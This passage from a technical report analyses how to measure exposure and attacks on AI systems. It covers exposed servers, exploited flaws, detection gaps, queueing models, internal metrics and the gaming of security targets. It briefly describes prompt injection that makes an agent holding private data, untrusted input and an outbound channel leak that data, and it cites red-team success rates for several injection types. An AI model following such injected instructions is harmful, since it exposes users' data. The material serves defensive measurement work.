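The method works best when harm follows from ordinary use, as crashes follow from driving. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that intentional harms don't fit this assumption, because attackers don't disclose their activity and failed attacks go unreported. Their Appendix D2 shows the consequences for cyberattacks, using the question of how many financial companies with at least 1,000 employees suffer data breaches as a result of AI-enabled attacks. The attackers use AI as a tool, and the target may be a bank that has no AI. The result therefore doesn't apply to attacks on AI systems, though measuring those attacks involves similar obstacles.

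On the harm side, Verizon's reports recorded 117 breaches at large financial companies in the first year and 50 in the second, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose by 40%. The fall at large companies is probably noise, because the reports don't give the size of most breached companies and Verizon's data contributors change every year. Breaches made up 87% of recorded incidents at large companies in the first year and 96% in the second, most likely because companies deal with failed attacks internally. The reports also don't show which breaches involved AI, so Mengesha and colleagues assumed that almost all sophisticated attacks on the sector now use it. In effect, they studied sophisticated attacks in general instead of AI-enabled attacks specifically.

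To measure exposure, they needed the number of attempted attacks, but they found no usable source. They could estimate the number of large financial companies, at 1,500 to 2,500, but it hardly changes from year to year, so dividing by it would barely change the trend in breaches. Because they could measure neither trend, they labeled the case unclassifiable, as they did with investment scams that use deepfakes.

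### Exposed AI servers and exploited flaws

The opportunity for attack is easier to measure for exposed AI servers than for banks, because scans can count the servers. The number of takeovers is difficult to measure. The closest series with two periods is VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws in AI products, which doesn't match the scans well.

| | Exposed hosts | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Internet address | Flaw in a product |
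| Dates | October 2025 and July 2026 | All of 2025 and the first half of 2026 |
| Products | AI tools that the scanner recognises | Any that VulnCheck classes as AI |
| Effect of an attack on 10,000 servers through one new flaw | Up to 10,000 of the addresses counted | One entry |

The flaw counts and the host scans both measure change over nine months. The counts cover 2025 and the first half of 2026, whose midpoints are nine months apart. The two scans were also nine months apart, though each took place about three months after the corresponding midpoint. Exposed hosts rose by a factor of 1.63. Newly exploited flaws rose from 14 in all of 2025 to 28 in the first half of 2026, a fourfold increase in the monthly rate. The monthly number of newly exploited flaws per exposed host therefore rose by a factor of about 2.5.

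Counts this small need an interval. If attackers' behaviour stayed exactly the same, the number of newly exploited flaws would still vary by chance from one half-year to the next. The Poisson distribution describes this variation for events that occur independently at a steady rate. The lower end of the 95% interval is the rate at which 28 or more events would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 28 or fewer would. A spreadsheet gives both:

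lower = CHISQ.INV(0.025, 2 × 28) ÷ 2 ≈ 19

upper = CHISQ.INV(0.975, 2 × 28 + 2) ÷ 2 ≈ 40

The same formulas give an interval of about 8 to 23 for the 2025 count of 14 flaws. These intervals account only for chance, not for new sources of evidence or a different definition of an AI product.

In the simulation, these intervals correspond to uncertainty factors of about 1.7 for 2025 and 1.45 for 2026. With a factor of 1.2 for each host count, the result is 98% escalating. Leaving out the ten flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers use on its decoys lowers that figure to about 69%, because the decoys only began supplying evidence to the catalogue in October 2025.

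Even 98% would not answer the original question about takeovers per reachable server. It means that attackers are starting to use more distinct flaws per exposed host, but they could use twice as many flaws to break into half as many servers. The original question therefore belongs in tier 4, abstain.

It is more natural to compare exploited flaws with the number of flaws disclosed in AI products. The exploited share of those flaws stayed at about 2.5%, and its change was within the 5% band that counts as flat. Two reasonable measures of exposure therefore give different results, a 2.5-fold rise and no clear trend.

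Comparing within one product removes some of the mismatch but leaves very few events. Censys (2026) lists 18 CVEs for Langflow between 2024 and 2026, four of which are in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. The Poisson interval for four events runs from about 1 to 10, which is too wide to compare with the 169% growth in Langflow hosts. A better measure of attacks would be the number of Langflow servers with signs of a break-in, checked the same way at each scan.

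### What a change in detection can hide

Broader measures do show exposure growing faster than recorded events. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, compares an index of AI usage with an index of incidents. Usage rises substantially faster, and this result holds under extensive sensitivity tests. But the incident index combines actual harms, misuse that companies stopped and allegations in lawsuits, so it isn't a count of attacks. Reweighting its parts would not correct an error common to all of them, such as a decline in the proportion of incidents that anyone notices.

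An invented example shows how much such a fall could matter. It uses the actual growth in exposed hosts and assumes that every detected attack is recorded.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed systems | 100,000 | 163,000 | 1.63 times |
| Recorded attacks | 100 | 120 | 1.20 times |
| Recorded attacks per 100,000 systems | 100 | 74 | 0.74 times |
| Share detected | 50% | 30% | 0.60 times |
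| True attacks | 200 | 400 | 2.00 times |
| True attacks per 100,000 systems | 200 | 245 | 1.23 times |

Attacks have doubled, and each system is 23% more likely to suffer one than before, but each system seems about a quarter safer if judged by recorded attacks alone. Counting all attacks instead of only recorded ones changes the classification from mitigating to escalating, even though neither the scans nor the attack records contain a mistake.

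A fall to 0.74 is realistic. In VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), the ratio of exploited to published flaws for all software fell from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% a year later, the same proportional drop.

The general formula is:

change in true rate = change in recorded rate ÷ change in share detected

In this example, the true rate has risen if the share of attacks detected is now below 37% (0.74 × 50%). Whether that is plausible depends on who owns the 63,000 additional systems. If attackers hit old and new systems equally often and the owners of the old ones still detect half of the attacks, the overall share falls below 37% when the new owners detect fewer than about 16% of the attacks on their systems. It falls to 31% when they detect none. A drop to 30% would therefore require the original owners to have become slightly worse at detection too,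 or attackers to have hit the new systems more often than the old ones.

The simulation can include uncertainty about the share of attacks detected. If the analyst is sure that this share stayed the same, the simulation classifies the table's recorded figures as mitigating in about 94% of runs (with each exposure count uncertain by a factor of 1.1 and Poisson intervals for the attacks). If the analyst knows the share in each period only to within a factor of 2, about 32% of runs are mitigating and 56% are unclassifiable. In that case, measuring the share detected would improve the answer far more than a more accurate scan would.

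### Four explanations for a gap

Exposure may grow faster than recorded attacks because attackers are busy with easier targets, defences are working, attacks are going undetected, or attackers have not yet caught up with the adoption of AI systems. Each explanation implies a different pattern of attempted and successful attacks.

| Explanation | Attempts per decoy | Successes per attempt on real systems | Other evidence to look for |
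|---|---|---|---|
| Easier targets | Fall | Steady | More attempts on other software |
| Working defences | Steady | Fall | More logins and updated versions, better results in repeated tests |
| Unseen attacks | Steady | Steady | Random checks find more break-ins than the records suggest |
| Lag behind adoption | Low for new products, then rising | Steady | More attacks per host on older products |

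AI products accounted for almost 6% of the flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026 (CyberScoop, 2026), up from 1.6% in 2025, so attackers seem to be moving towards them. Content management systems, network edge devices, operating systems (nearly 9%) and server software (8%) still had larger shares. The number of addresses visiting HoneyLabs' sensors was fairly level from March to mid-May 2026. If each sensor attracts about as much attention as a real server, level traffic per sensor means that total attempts are growing as fast as the number of servers. If the decline in late May continued, it would suggest that attempts are growing more slowly than the number of servers.

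Working defences are a more convincing explanation for some systems than for others. In the chatbot example, Mengesha and colleagues could see a reason for the improvement. They estimated from OpenAI's figures that ChatGPT's share of undesired responses in conversations about self-harm fell from about 60% in 2024 to 8% in late 2025. Red-team results also support this explanation for prompt injection, since Claude Opus 5 resisted it better than Opus 4.8. The explanation is less convincing for exposed servers. More than three quarters of the n8n servers with a visible version still run one affected by a critical flaw, so careful maintenance is unlikely to explain a low number of recorded attacks on them.

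Some attacks go unseen for a long time, as the first ShadowRay campaign did for about seven months. The catalogues also differ. Garrity reports that VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks through 61 of the flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, and that only 12 of those 61 were in CISA's catalogue. CISA chooses which flaws to list, so it may have known about some of the other 49.

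Epidemiologists estimate missing cases by comparing two lists, a method called capture–recapture:

estimated total = cases on list A × cases on list B ÷ cases on both

Suppose one source lists 40 attacks, another lists 30, and 12 appear on both. The estimated total is 100, while the two lists together contain 58, so the share on record is 58%. Repeating this each year would show whether the share is falling. The lists have to be independent. If both sources draw on the same security blogs, they will overlap too much and the estimated total will be too low. The method also misses any kind of attack that neither source could detect.

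A constant lag between exposure and attacks widens the gap between them only while the growth of exposure is speeding up. Suppose exposure grows by 5.6% a month and the number of attacks always matches the exposure of six months earlier. Attacks per host are then 28% lower than they would be without the lag, but they stay at that level because both series grow at the same rate. If hosts had instead grown by 2% a month before October 2025 and by 5.6% afterwards, attacks would have grown by a factor of 1.33 between October 2025 and July 2026, and hosts by a factor of 1.63. Testing whether a lag explains the gap therefore requires host counts from before October 2025, as well as attack rates for products of equal age.

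Recorded attacks can lag behind exposure because reports arrive late or because attackers take time to act. An analyst can tell these apart by saving a copy of the attack record each quarter and checking whether later copies add attacks to earlier periods. Late reports will raise the earlier counts, but if attackers were slow to act, those counts will stay low and the new attacks will have later dates.

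### Why more deployment need not mean more breaches

Working defences could keep the number of breaches level even while companies deploy much more AI. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, shows this with a contest model, in which the outcome depends on the balance between attack surface and defence. If a company deploys an amount α of AI and spends d on defending it, then:

breach probability = α ÷ (α + d)

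A breach costs λαθ, where λ is the severity of losses at that company and θ is the capability of its AI. Capability raises the cost because Choi assumes that companies give more capable systems broader access before they have the controls to contain them. The company chooses d to minimise the expected loss plus the spending on defence:

λθα² ÷ (α + d) + d

Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives α + d = α√(λθ). Substituting this into the breach probability gives 1 ÷ √(λθ), which does not depend on α. A company that doubles its deployment also doubles its defence, and the probability of a breach stays the same. The table assumes λθ = 4.

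| | Deployment | Defence | Breach probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 50% | 2.0 |
| Deployment doubles, defence keeps pace | 2 | 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| Deployment doubles, defence stays the same | 2 | 1 | 67% | 5.3 |

Even without additional defence, the breach probability rises by a third instead of doubling. The expected loss at least doubles in both cases, so the number of breached companies could stay level while the damage grows. Choi also interprets the probability as the fraction of the AI-related surface that the company leaves undefended. Under that interpretation, the undefended surface doubles along with deployment, so a count of vulnerable servers will show an increase that a count of breached companies will not.

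The cancellation depends on the attack surface growing in proportion to deployment. It may grow faster, for example when each new agent can pass instructions to all the others. Choi represents this by replacing α with α^β in the breach probability. With β above 1, the probability rises with deployment even under the best defence, in proportion to α^((β−1)/2). For β = 1.5, doubling deployment raises a breach probability of 50% to 59%. The probability would grow as fast as deployment only if β were 3.

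The model is theoretical, and Choi doesn't estimate β or test the prediction on breach data. The model also assumes that companies know their risks and adjust their defences immediately. If λθ is 1 or less, the best choice is to spend nothing on defending the AI, which leaves its whole attack surface exposed. This case may describe many hobbyists' servers better than the balance calculated in the table.

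Companies in the model also choose how much AI to deploy, so exposure can respond to danger. In Choi's illustration, the best level of deployment for a company with severe losses (λ = 2) falls from 1.50 to 1.00 as the AI's capability rises from 0.5 to 2, because each breach does more damage. If hospitals took their AI servers offline for this reason, a scan would show exposure falling because the expected damage had risen.

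## Tracking exposure inside an organisation

A company can count much of what outside scans miss, such as agents behind its firewall, the permissions those agents hold and the actions they take. It can also record when each exposure began and ended, which outsiders usually have to estimate. A few measures are enough if the security team calculates them the same way for years.

### Seven measures to keep

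For these measures, one exposure is a single condition that gives an attacker an opportunity, such as a model server without a login or a critical flaw on one machine.

| Measure | Formula | Data source | Frequency | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory coverage | AI systems found by an independent search that are also in the inventory ÷ all AI systems the search found | Payment, network and sign-on records | Quarterly | The search starts from the inventory, so both miss the same systems |
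| AI services reachable without login | Number of services that answer a harmless request without credentials | Scans from outside and inside the network | Weekly | Scanning only from outside |
| Agents with the "lethal trifecta" | Agents that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out ÷ all agents | Agent settings and lists of tools | Monthly, and whenever tools change | Overlooking a way out |
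| Credentials and write permissions per agent | Median and highest number of each | Identity system, settings of connected services | Monthly | Leaving out permissions inherited from a user or group |
| Exposure-days | Sum of the days that each exposure was open during the period | Change records and scans | Quarterly | Starting the clock at discovery |
| Age of unpatched critical flaws | Median and 90th percentile of the days since the flaw became public or the team installed the software, whichever is later | Vulnerability scanner, installation records | Weekly | Reporting only flaws that the team has already fixed |
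| Share of agent actions logged | Actions in the agent log ÷ actions in the connected services' own records | Both sets of logs | Monthly | Taking both numbers from the agent log |

Nobody knows how many AI systems a large company has, but capture–recapture can estimate the number by comparing the company's inventory with an independent search. Suppose a search of payment records finds 50 AI systems, 40 of which are in the inventory. The inventory then covers an estimated 80% of systems, so if it lists 200, the company has about 250. But payment records miss free accounts. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and 67% of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts. Network records can reveal some of this use.

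Low coverage makes the other measures less meaningful. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (Corona-Fraga, Díaz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 organisations, including a financial company that had not registered 369 of its 437 devices. Its logging coverage was reported only as below 91%, but this was the highest band among the 15. The company monitored its few servers well, but most of its other devices were missing from its inventory.

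The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out. An attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent with all three send out the private data. Removing any one of them prevents this attack. The ability to send data out is easy to overlook, because an agent that can load an image from a web address can leak data by including it in that address. Two connected agents can also have all three between them, for example if one reads strangers' emails and passes messages to another that has customer files and web access. The team should therefore check connected groups of agents as well as single ones.

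An agent without private data can still do damage if it reads untrusted text and can change things, so the team also needs to count write permissions, meaning the services in which an agent can create, alter, delete or publish something. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, combine credentials and available actions into one privilege level:

privilege = α × number of credentials + β × log(number of available actions + 1)

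The analyst chooses the weights α and β. Because of the logarithm, the first few actions add more than later ones. Each credential adds the same amount, however, so ten read-only keys count ten times as much as one key to the payment system. A list of the most powerful credentials is more useful than this total.

Jamshidi and colleagues also tested how risk grows with the number of agents. Attacks succeeded in 24% of trials with one agent, and in 86% with seven agents and a controller that carried out any action at least one of them proposed. The rate would be almost the same if each of the seven agents independently had a 24% chance of falling for the attack (1 − 0.76^7 = 85%). The increase would be smaller if agents that share a model tended to fall for the same text.

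Exposure-days combine the number of exposures with their duration. One server left open for 30 days adds as much as ten servers left open for three days each. The team should measure duration from when the exposure began, since otherwise a server that went unnoticed for a year counts as new on the day someone finds it. The team can also plot a survival curve, which shows the share of exposures still open after 7, 28 and 90 days. IT Brief New Zealand reports that conventional patching metrics don't show how long flaws stay open while there is an active risk of exploitation.

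### Why the number of open exposures changes

The number of open exposures depends on how fast new ones appear and how long they last:

open exposures = arrival rate × average time open

If 20 new exposures appear each week and stay open for six weeks on average, about 120 are open at any time. If arrivals double to 40 a week, the team has to cut the average to three weeks to stay at 120.

This relation, known as Little's law, holds for averages over a period in which the total isn't steadily rising or falling. It can also help find gaps in the records. If the records list 20 arrivals a week and exposures stay open for an average of six weeks, about 120 should be open at once. If a scan finds 200, the records are probably missing some arrivals or some very old exposures.

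The formula only works with the mean time open, which can be far from the median. Suppose the team closes 18 of each week's 20 exposures after two weeks and the other two after 42 weeks. The mean is six weeks and the median is two, so using the median would give 40 open exposures instead of 120. The slowest tenth of new exposures accounts for 84 (2 × 42) of those 120, or 70%.

Long delays like these are common in real software. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) examined about 4,400 flaws in 260 open-source projects and found that very long patching times were much more frequent than a simple exponential model would predict. They also show that these long delays make the number of open flaws recover slowly from disturbances, so one bad quarter can affect the figures for several more.

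### When attackers and defenders both speed up

AI tools can help attackers find and exploit flaws faster, and help defenders find and patch them faster. Whether these effects cancel out depends on which rates change and on what the team measures.

Yun and colleagues treat open flaws as a queue. New flaws join it, and each one leaves when defenders patch it or an attacker exploits it. In their example, patching capacity is fixed, while the rate of exploits rises with the number of open flaws. They compare a baseline without AI to two cases where AI makes one or both sides four times as fast.

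| Per unit of time | New flaws | Patching capacity | Exploits | Average backlog (% of a reference level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 | 42% |
| AI on both sides | 20 | 10 | 8.24 | 42% |
| AI for attackers only | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 | 81% |

With AI on both sides, the backlog stays the same because four times as many flaws arrive and each stays open for a quarter of the time. Attackers still exploit the same share of flaws, so exploits rise fourfold, and a team that tracked only its backlog would miss the increase.

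(The exploit rates look too low. If five flaws arrive and defenders patch at most 2.5, attackers have to exploit at least 2.5 for the backlog to stay level. On that basis the three rates would be 2.5, 10 and 17.5, which leaves the fourfold increase intact.)

The backlog can also stay fairly stable while defences get worse. In another example, Yun and colleagues cut patching capacity from a quarter of the arrival rate to a tenth. The average backlog rises only from 52% to 57% of the reference level, but exploits rise from about 70 to 84 per unit of time. The backlog grows little because flaws leave the queue when they are exploited as well as when they are patched. A company should therefore record why each exposure closed as well as when.

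Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, split the time open into the time until defenders discover a flaw, the wait until someone works on it, and the patching itself. In their model:

average time open = 1 ÷ discovery rate + 1 ÷ (patching rate − arrival rate)

In this model, a flaw can have many exploits, and each active attacker attracts others. The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if the attackers' growth rate is below both the discovery rate and the gap between the patching and arrival rates. Cosandal and colleagues then double the capabilities of both attackers and defenders.

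| | Starting point | Attack and defence doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' growth rate | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Discovery rate | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Patching rate minus arrival rate | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Average time open | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| Expected exploits per flaw | 34 | Unbounded |

The average flaw stays open less than a third as long, but the expected number of exploits no longer has a limit because attackers now multiply faster than defenders discover flaws. The attackers' growth rate more than triples because the rate at which each attacker attracts others doubles from 0.40 to 0.80, while the rate at which attackers leave stays at 0.25.

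The expected number of exploits is unbounded because a few flaws go undiscovered for a very long time and attract so many attackers, not because every flaw has endless exploits. The real supply of attackers is finite, and the expected number also stays finite in a second version of the model, where attackers' interest fades. The example is best read as a warning that the average time a flaw stays open can fall while the worst cases become more dangerous.

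The two papers are consistent. If flaws also appeared twice as fast and attackers also left twice as fast, the formula of Cosandal and colleagues would again give 34 exploits per flaw. Twice as many flaws would appear each month, so exploits per month would double, in line with the result of Yun and colleagues. When every rate rises by the same factor, the backlog and the risk per flaw stay the same, but exploits per month increase. If discovery falls behind the other rates, the risk per flaw can rise sharply.

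Cosandal and colleagues show that, when the discovery and patching rates have a fixed total, flaws stay open for the shortest average time if discovery takes as long, on average, as waiting and patching together. If flaws arrive at a rate of 0.3 and the two rates total 0.7, the best split is 0.2 for discovery and 0.5 for patching, which leaves flaws open for 10 time units on average. Moving 0.1 from patching to discovery raises the average to 13.3. The result assumes that increasing either rate takes the same resources, which will rarely be true in practice. To find its own bottleneck, a team needs to know when each exposure began, when somebody discovered it and when it closed.

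### Four quarters at an invented company

Suppose a company tracks its AI systems for a year. On the first day of the third quarter, it introduces a new discovery tool that finds many systems the old one missed. These are its figures as recorded, with 90 days in each quarter:

| As recorded | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 200 | 220 | 420 | 441 |
| Exposure-days | 3,600 | 3,420 | 5,940 | 4,620 |

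In the third quarter, the inventory seems to grow by 91% and exposure-days by 74%. The company had kept the old tool running, and it found 240 systems with 3,240 exposure-days, a 9% rise in systems and a 5% fall in exposure-days.

The overlap provides a correction factor for each series:

systems: 420 ÷ 240 = 1.75

exposure-days: 5,940 ÷ 3,240 ≈ 1.83

The factors differ because the systems that the old tool missed had slightly more exposure-days each. Multiplying the first two quarters by these factors gives a restated series:

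| Restated | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 350 | 385 | 420 | 441 |
| Exposure-days | 6,600 | 6,270 | 5,940 | 4,620 |
| Exposure-days per system | 18.9 | 16.3 | 14.1 | 10.5 |

The recorded figures show a 28% rise in exposure-days over the year, while the restated ones show a 30% fall.

The restatement assumes that the old tool missed the same proportion of systems in every quarter. The company can test this by running both tools again in the fourth quarter, when the old one finds 250 systems and the new one finds 440, a factor of 1.76. It can also check when the 180 additional systems from the third quarter went into service. Of these, 140 were already in service in the first quarter and 162 in the second, which gives totals of 340 and 382, close to the restated 350 and 385. These totals will be slightly low because they leave out systems that the company retired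 before the new tool arrived.

Dividing exposure-days by 90 gives an average of about 73 open exposures in the first quarter and 51 in the fourth. If about 10 new exposures appeared each week at the start of the year and 12 at the end, Little's law implies that the average time open fell from roughly 7.3 weeks to 4.3. These times are approximate because the number of open exposures was falling. The improvement came from closing exposures much sooner, even though the company was creating them faster.

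The new tool also inflated the attack figures, because the company began collecting logs from the systems it had just found. To avoid another false jump, the team tracks attacks on the 150 systems whose logging stayed the same all year.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack attempts, all logged systems | 300 | 318 | 540 | 575 |
| Attack attempts, 150 systems logged all year | 300 | 318 | 309 | 327 |
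| Confirmed incidents | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Attempts on the 150 systems rose by 9%, from 300 to 327. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, especially as attempts often come in bursts. Three of the four confirmed incidents happened in the second half of the year, but if the risk were constant, at least three of four would fall in that half 31% of the time. One of the third-quarter incidents was on a system that the old tool had never found, so the company could have missed a similar incident earlier.

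The data allow a finding of two sentences:

Between the first and fourth quarters, the number of AI systems grew by about 26% and their total exposure-days fell by about 30%, after correction for a new discovery tool. Attack attempts on the systems monitored all year showed no clear change, and four confirmed incidents are too few to show a trend.

The company can't claim that closing exposures sooner prevented attacks. To show that, it would need data on many more incidents, or a comparison with similar systems where exposures stayed open longer.

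### What a single score hides

Executives often prefer one number to seven. Jamshidi and colleagues calculate a score for OpenClaw's attack surface by adding up its interfaces:

attack surface = Σ (exploit probability × impact × privilege gain × persistence)

Each factor is scaled from 0 to 1. Multiplying the factors implies a judgement about their relative importance, even though the formula has no explicit weights. If the other factors are equal, an interface that attackers breach in 80% of attempts with an impact of 0.1 scores the same as one they breach in 8% of attempts with an impact of 1. A hospital might tolerate frequent minor breaches but not rarer ones with the maximum impact. Scaling the factors also requires judgement. For example, privilege gain is the ratio of an attacker's privileges after the exploit to those before it, so someone has to decide how large a ratio counts as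 1.

The same total can describe very different systems. Suppose four interfaces score 0.10 each in one quarter, and 0.34, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02 in the next. The total is 0.40 both times, although one interface now accounts for 85% of it. Jamshidi and colleagues therefore also report entropy, a measure of how evenly the total is spread:

entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is each interface's share of the total. In the example, entropy falls from 1.39 to 0.59. In their OpenClaw tests it rose from 0.42 to 0.71 under prompt injection, so the risk had spread across more interfaces.

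An average can hide opposite movements as well. Jamshidi and colleagues measured how a set of defences changed the risk from four kinds of injection:

| Kind of injection | Change in risk score |
|---|---|
| Role confusion | −0.15 |
| Tool coercion | −0.06 |
| Policy-style jailbreak | −0.03 |
| Hidden instructions | +0.01 |
| Simple average | −0.06 |

The average suggests a moderate improvement, but the defences had no measurable effect on attacks that use hidden instructions, where the rise of 0.01 may be noise. That row would matter most to a company whose agents read web pages and email. Jamshidi and colleagues propose accepting a new defence only if it lowers both the total and the probability of failure at every trust boundary, meaning every point where data or commands pass into a more trusted part of the system. A company could apply the same rule to each kind of attack.

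The likelihood framework of Corona-Fraga and colleagues scores a whole organisation on four components, each from 0 to 1. Exposure (E) and motivation (M), which is how attractive the organisation is to attackers, raise the score. Traceability (T), meaning how well it records activity, and systems update (U), meaning how current its software is, lower it. With the default equal weights, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula simplifies to:

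likelihood score = (E × M) ÷ (E × M + T × U)

An organisation with E = 0.6, M = 0.5, T = 0.5 and U = 0.6 scores 0.5. If exposure (E) rises to 0.9 and traceability (T) to 0.75, the score is still 0.5. Equal weighting therefore lets better logging offset greater exposure, although logging mainly helps an organisation notice an attack and respond to it. Corona-Fraga and colleagues chose equal weights as a neutral default because they had too little data to estimate better ones, and they describe the result as an indicator, not an exact probability.

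The framework's method of weighting evidence can also produce false improvements. It weights each metric by the completeness, freshness and authority of its data, and data more than 180 days old get a freshness of 0.1. For example, if exposure is the weighted average of two metrics, 0.9 and 0.3, both with perfect evidence, the result is 0.6. If nobody then updates the data behind the 0.9 for more than 180 days, exposure drops to 0.35, although nothing has become safer. The framework has a rule that uncertain evidence can't improve the score for logging or patching, and it needs the same rule for exposure.

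Corona-Fraga and colleagues tested the framework on the 15 organisations. Before any changes, organisations with higher scores had more incidents (a correlation of 0.74). After the organisations introduced the recommended controls, incidents fell by 35% on average. But the study had no comparison group, and the score improves automatically when an organisation follows the recommendations, because the controls change the score's inputs. Better logging can also raise the number of recorded incidents. Two organisations at the top of the scale had almost the same score, 0.891 and 0.887, but had 30 and 49 incidents in six months.

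A score is still useful for deciding which of several hundred agents to review first. A rough ranking on one day doesn't need exact weights, and Corona-Fraga and colleagues found that a simple linear formula produced almost the same ranking of the 15 organisations. To follow a score over time, the team should keep the weights and scales fixed, show the components beside the total, and recalculate earlier quarters whenever the formula changes.

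### Targets and how people meet them

Measures become less reliable when managers reward people for improving them. A team that has to close 100 findings a quarter will probably start with the easiest. In the earlier example with 20 new exposures a week, the team could close 18 promptly and report a short median time to close, while the other two from each week made up most of the open exposures.

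| Target | How to meet it without reducing risk | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Close more findings | Close the easy ones, or split one finding into several | Exposure-days by severity, and the age of the oldest tenth |
| Fewer exposures per system | Leave risky systems out of the inventory, or add many harmless ones | Independent search, and a separate rate for systems that have existed all year |
| No services without a login | Add a shared or default password | Try common passwords |
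| Fewer agents with the trifecta | Split one agent into two that exchange messages | Trace the path of data through connected agents |
| Fewer credentials per agent | Replace several narrow keys with one powerful key | List what each key can do |
| Shorter time to fix | Leave difficult flaws open, so that they never enter the average | Survival curve that includes open flaws |
| More agent actions logged | Log harmless actions and exclude tools that are hard to monitor | Carry out test actions in every tool and look for them in the log |
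| Fewer confirmed incidents | Require more proof before confirming one | Have an outsider reclassify a sample of closed cases |

Leaving a system out of the inventory is especially tempting because it removes the system's exposures, unlogged actions and old flaws from the figures, which improves several measures at once. Someone outside the security team should therefore choose the sample for the coverage check, ideally from records the team doesn't control. The sample also has to be large enough, because even if all 60 systems in a random sample are in the inventory, up to about 5% of systems could still be missing from it.

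Some gaming of an exposure measure is hard to distinguish from real improvement. Splitting an agent in two can improve security if the agent that reads untrusted text can pass on only a number or a yes-or-no answer, but it does little if free text can pass between them. The check should therefore follow the data through both agents as well as examine their permissions.

### Verizon's remediation figures as a benchmark

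A company can compare its patching with figures from other organisations. The best-known figures cover flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Verizon reports that organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation also had 50% more of these flaws to deal with. CyberScoop reports that the data cover more than 13,000 organisations and that the median organisation had 11 of these flaws in 2024, which implies 16 or 17 in 2025.

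According to Security Point Break (2026), organisations proactively fixed 63.7 million instances of flaws in 2025, about 30% more than the year before. But the total number of instances rose faster, from 296 million to 527 million, so the share fixed proactively fell from about 17% to 12%. A company that reports only the number of fixes would show an improvement even when the share it fixes has fallen.

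The benchmark depends heavily on the unit counted. Empirical Security's *The DBIR Confirms the New Bottleneck in Security* cites another figure from Verizon's analysis, that 35% of instances were still open after 28 days. Organisations had therefore closed 65% within four weeks, far more than the 26% fully fixed. The figures probably differ because an instance is one flaw on one machine, while a full fix requires a patch on every affected machine. An organisation that patches 95 of 100 affected machines has closed 95% of the instances but has not fully fixed the flaw.

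The 43-day median probably describes only completed fixes. If organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws, more than half were still open, so a median that included the open ones would be longer than the time observed so far. A company that includes open flaws in its own median will look worse by comparison, even if it patches just as fast.

The figures also draw on remediation records, which probably leave out organisations that don't scan for flaws. Abbasi (2026) says in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that his employer, the security company Qualys, contributed more than a billion of these records from four annual reporting cycles. The benchmark isn't specific to AI, and CISA's catalogue contains few AI products. A company should therefore first compare its results for all listed flaws, calculated in the same way, with the benchmark, and then compare its AI systems with the rest of its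 software.

Another Verizon figure, on the cloud accounts of third parties such as suppliers, is more relevant to agents' credentials and permissions. Half of the findings about missing or weak multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) were resolved within a month, but it took almost eight months to resolve half of those about weak passwords and badly set permissions. The mean time for these is probably longer, but even with a mean of eight months, two new permission faults a week would leave about 70 open at any time.
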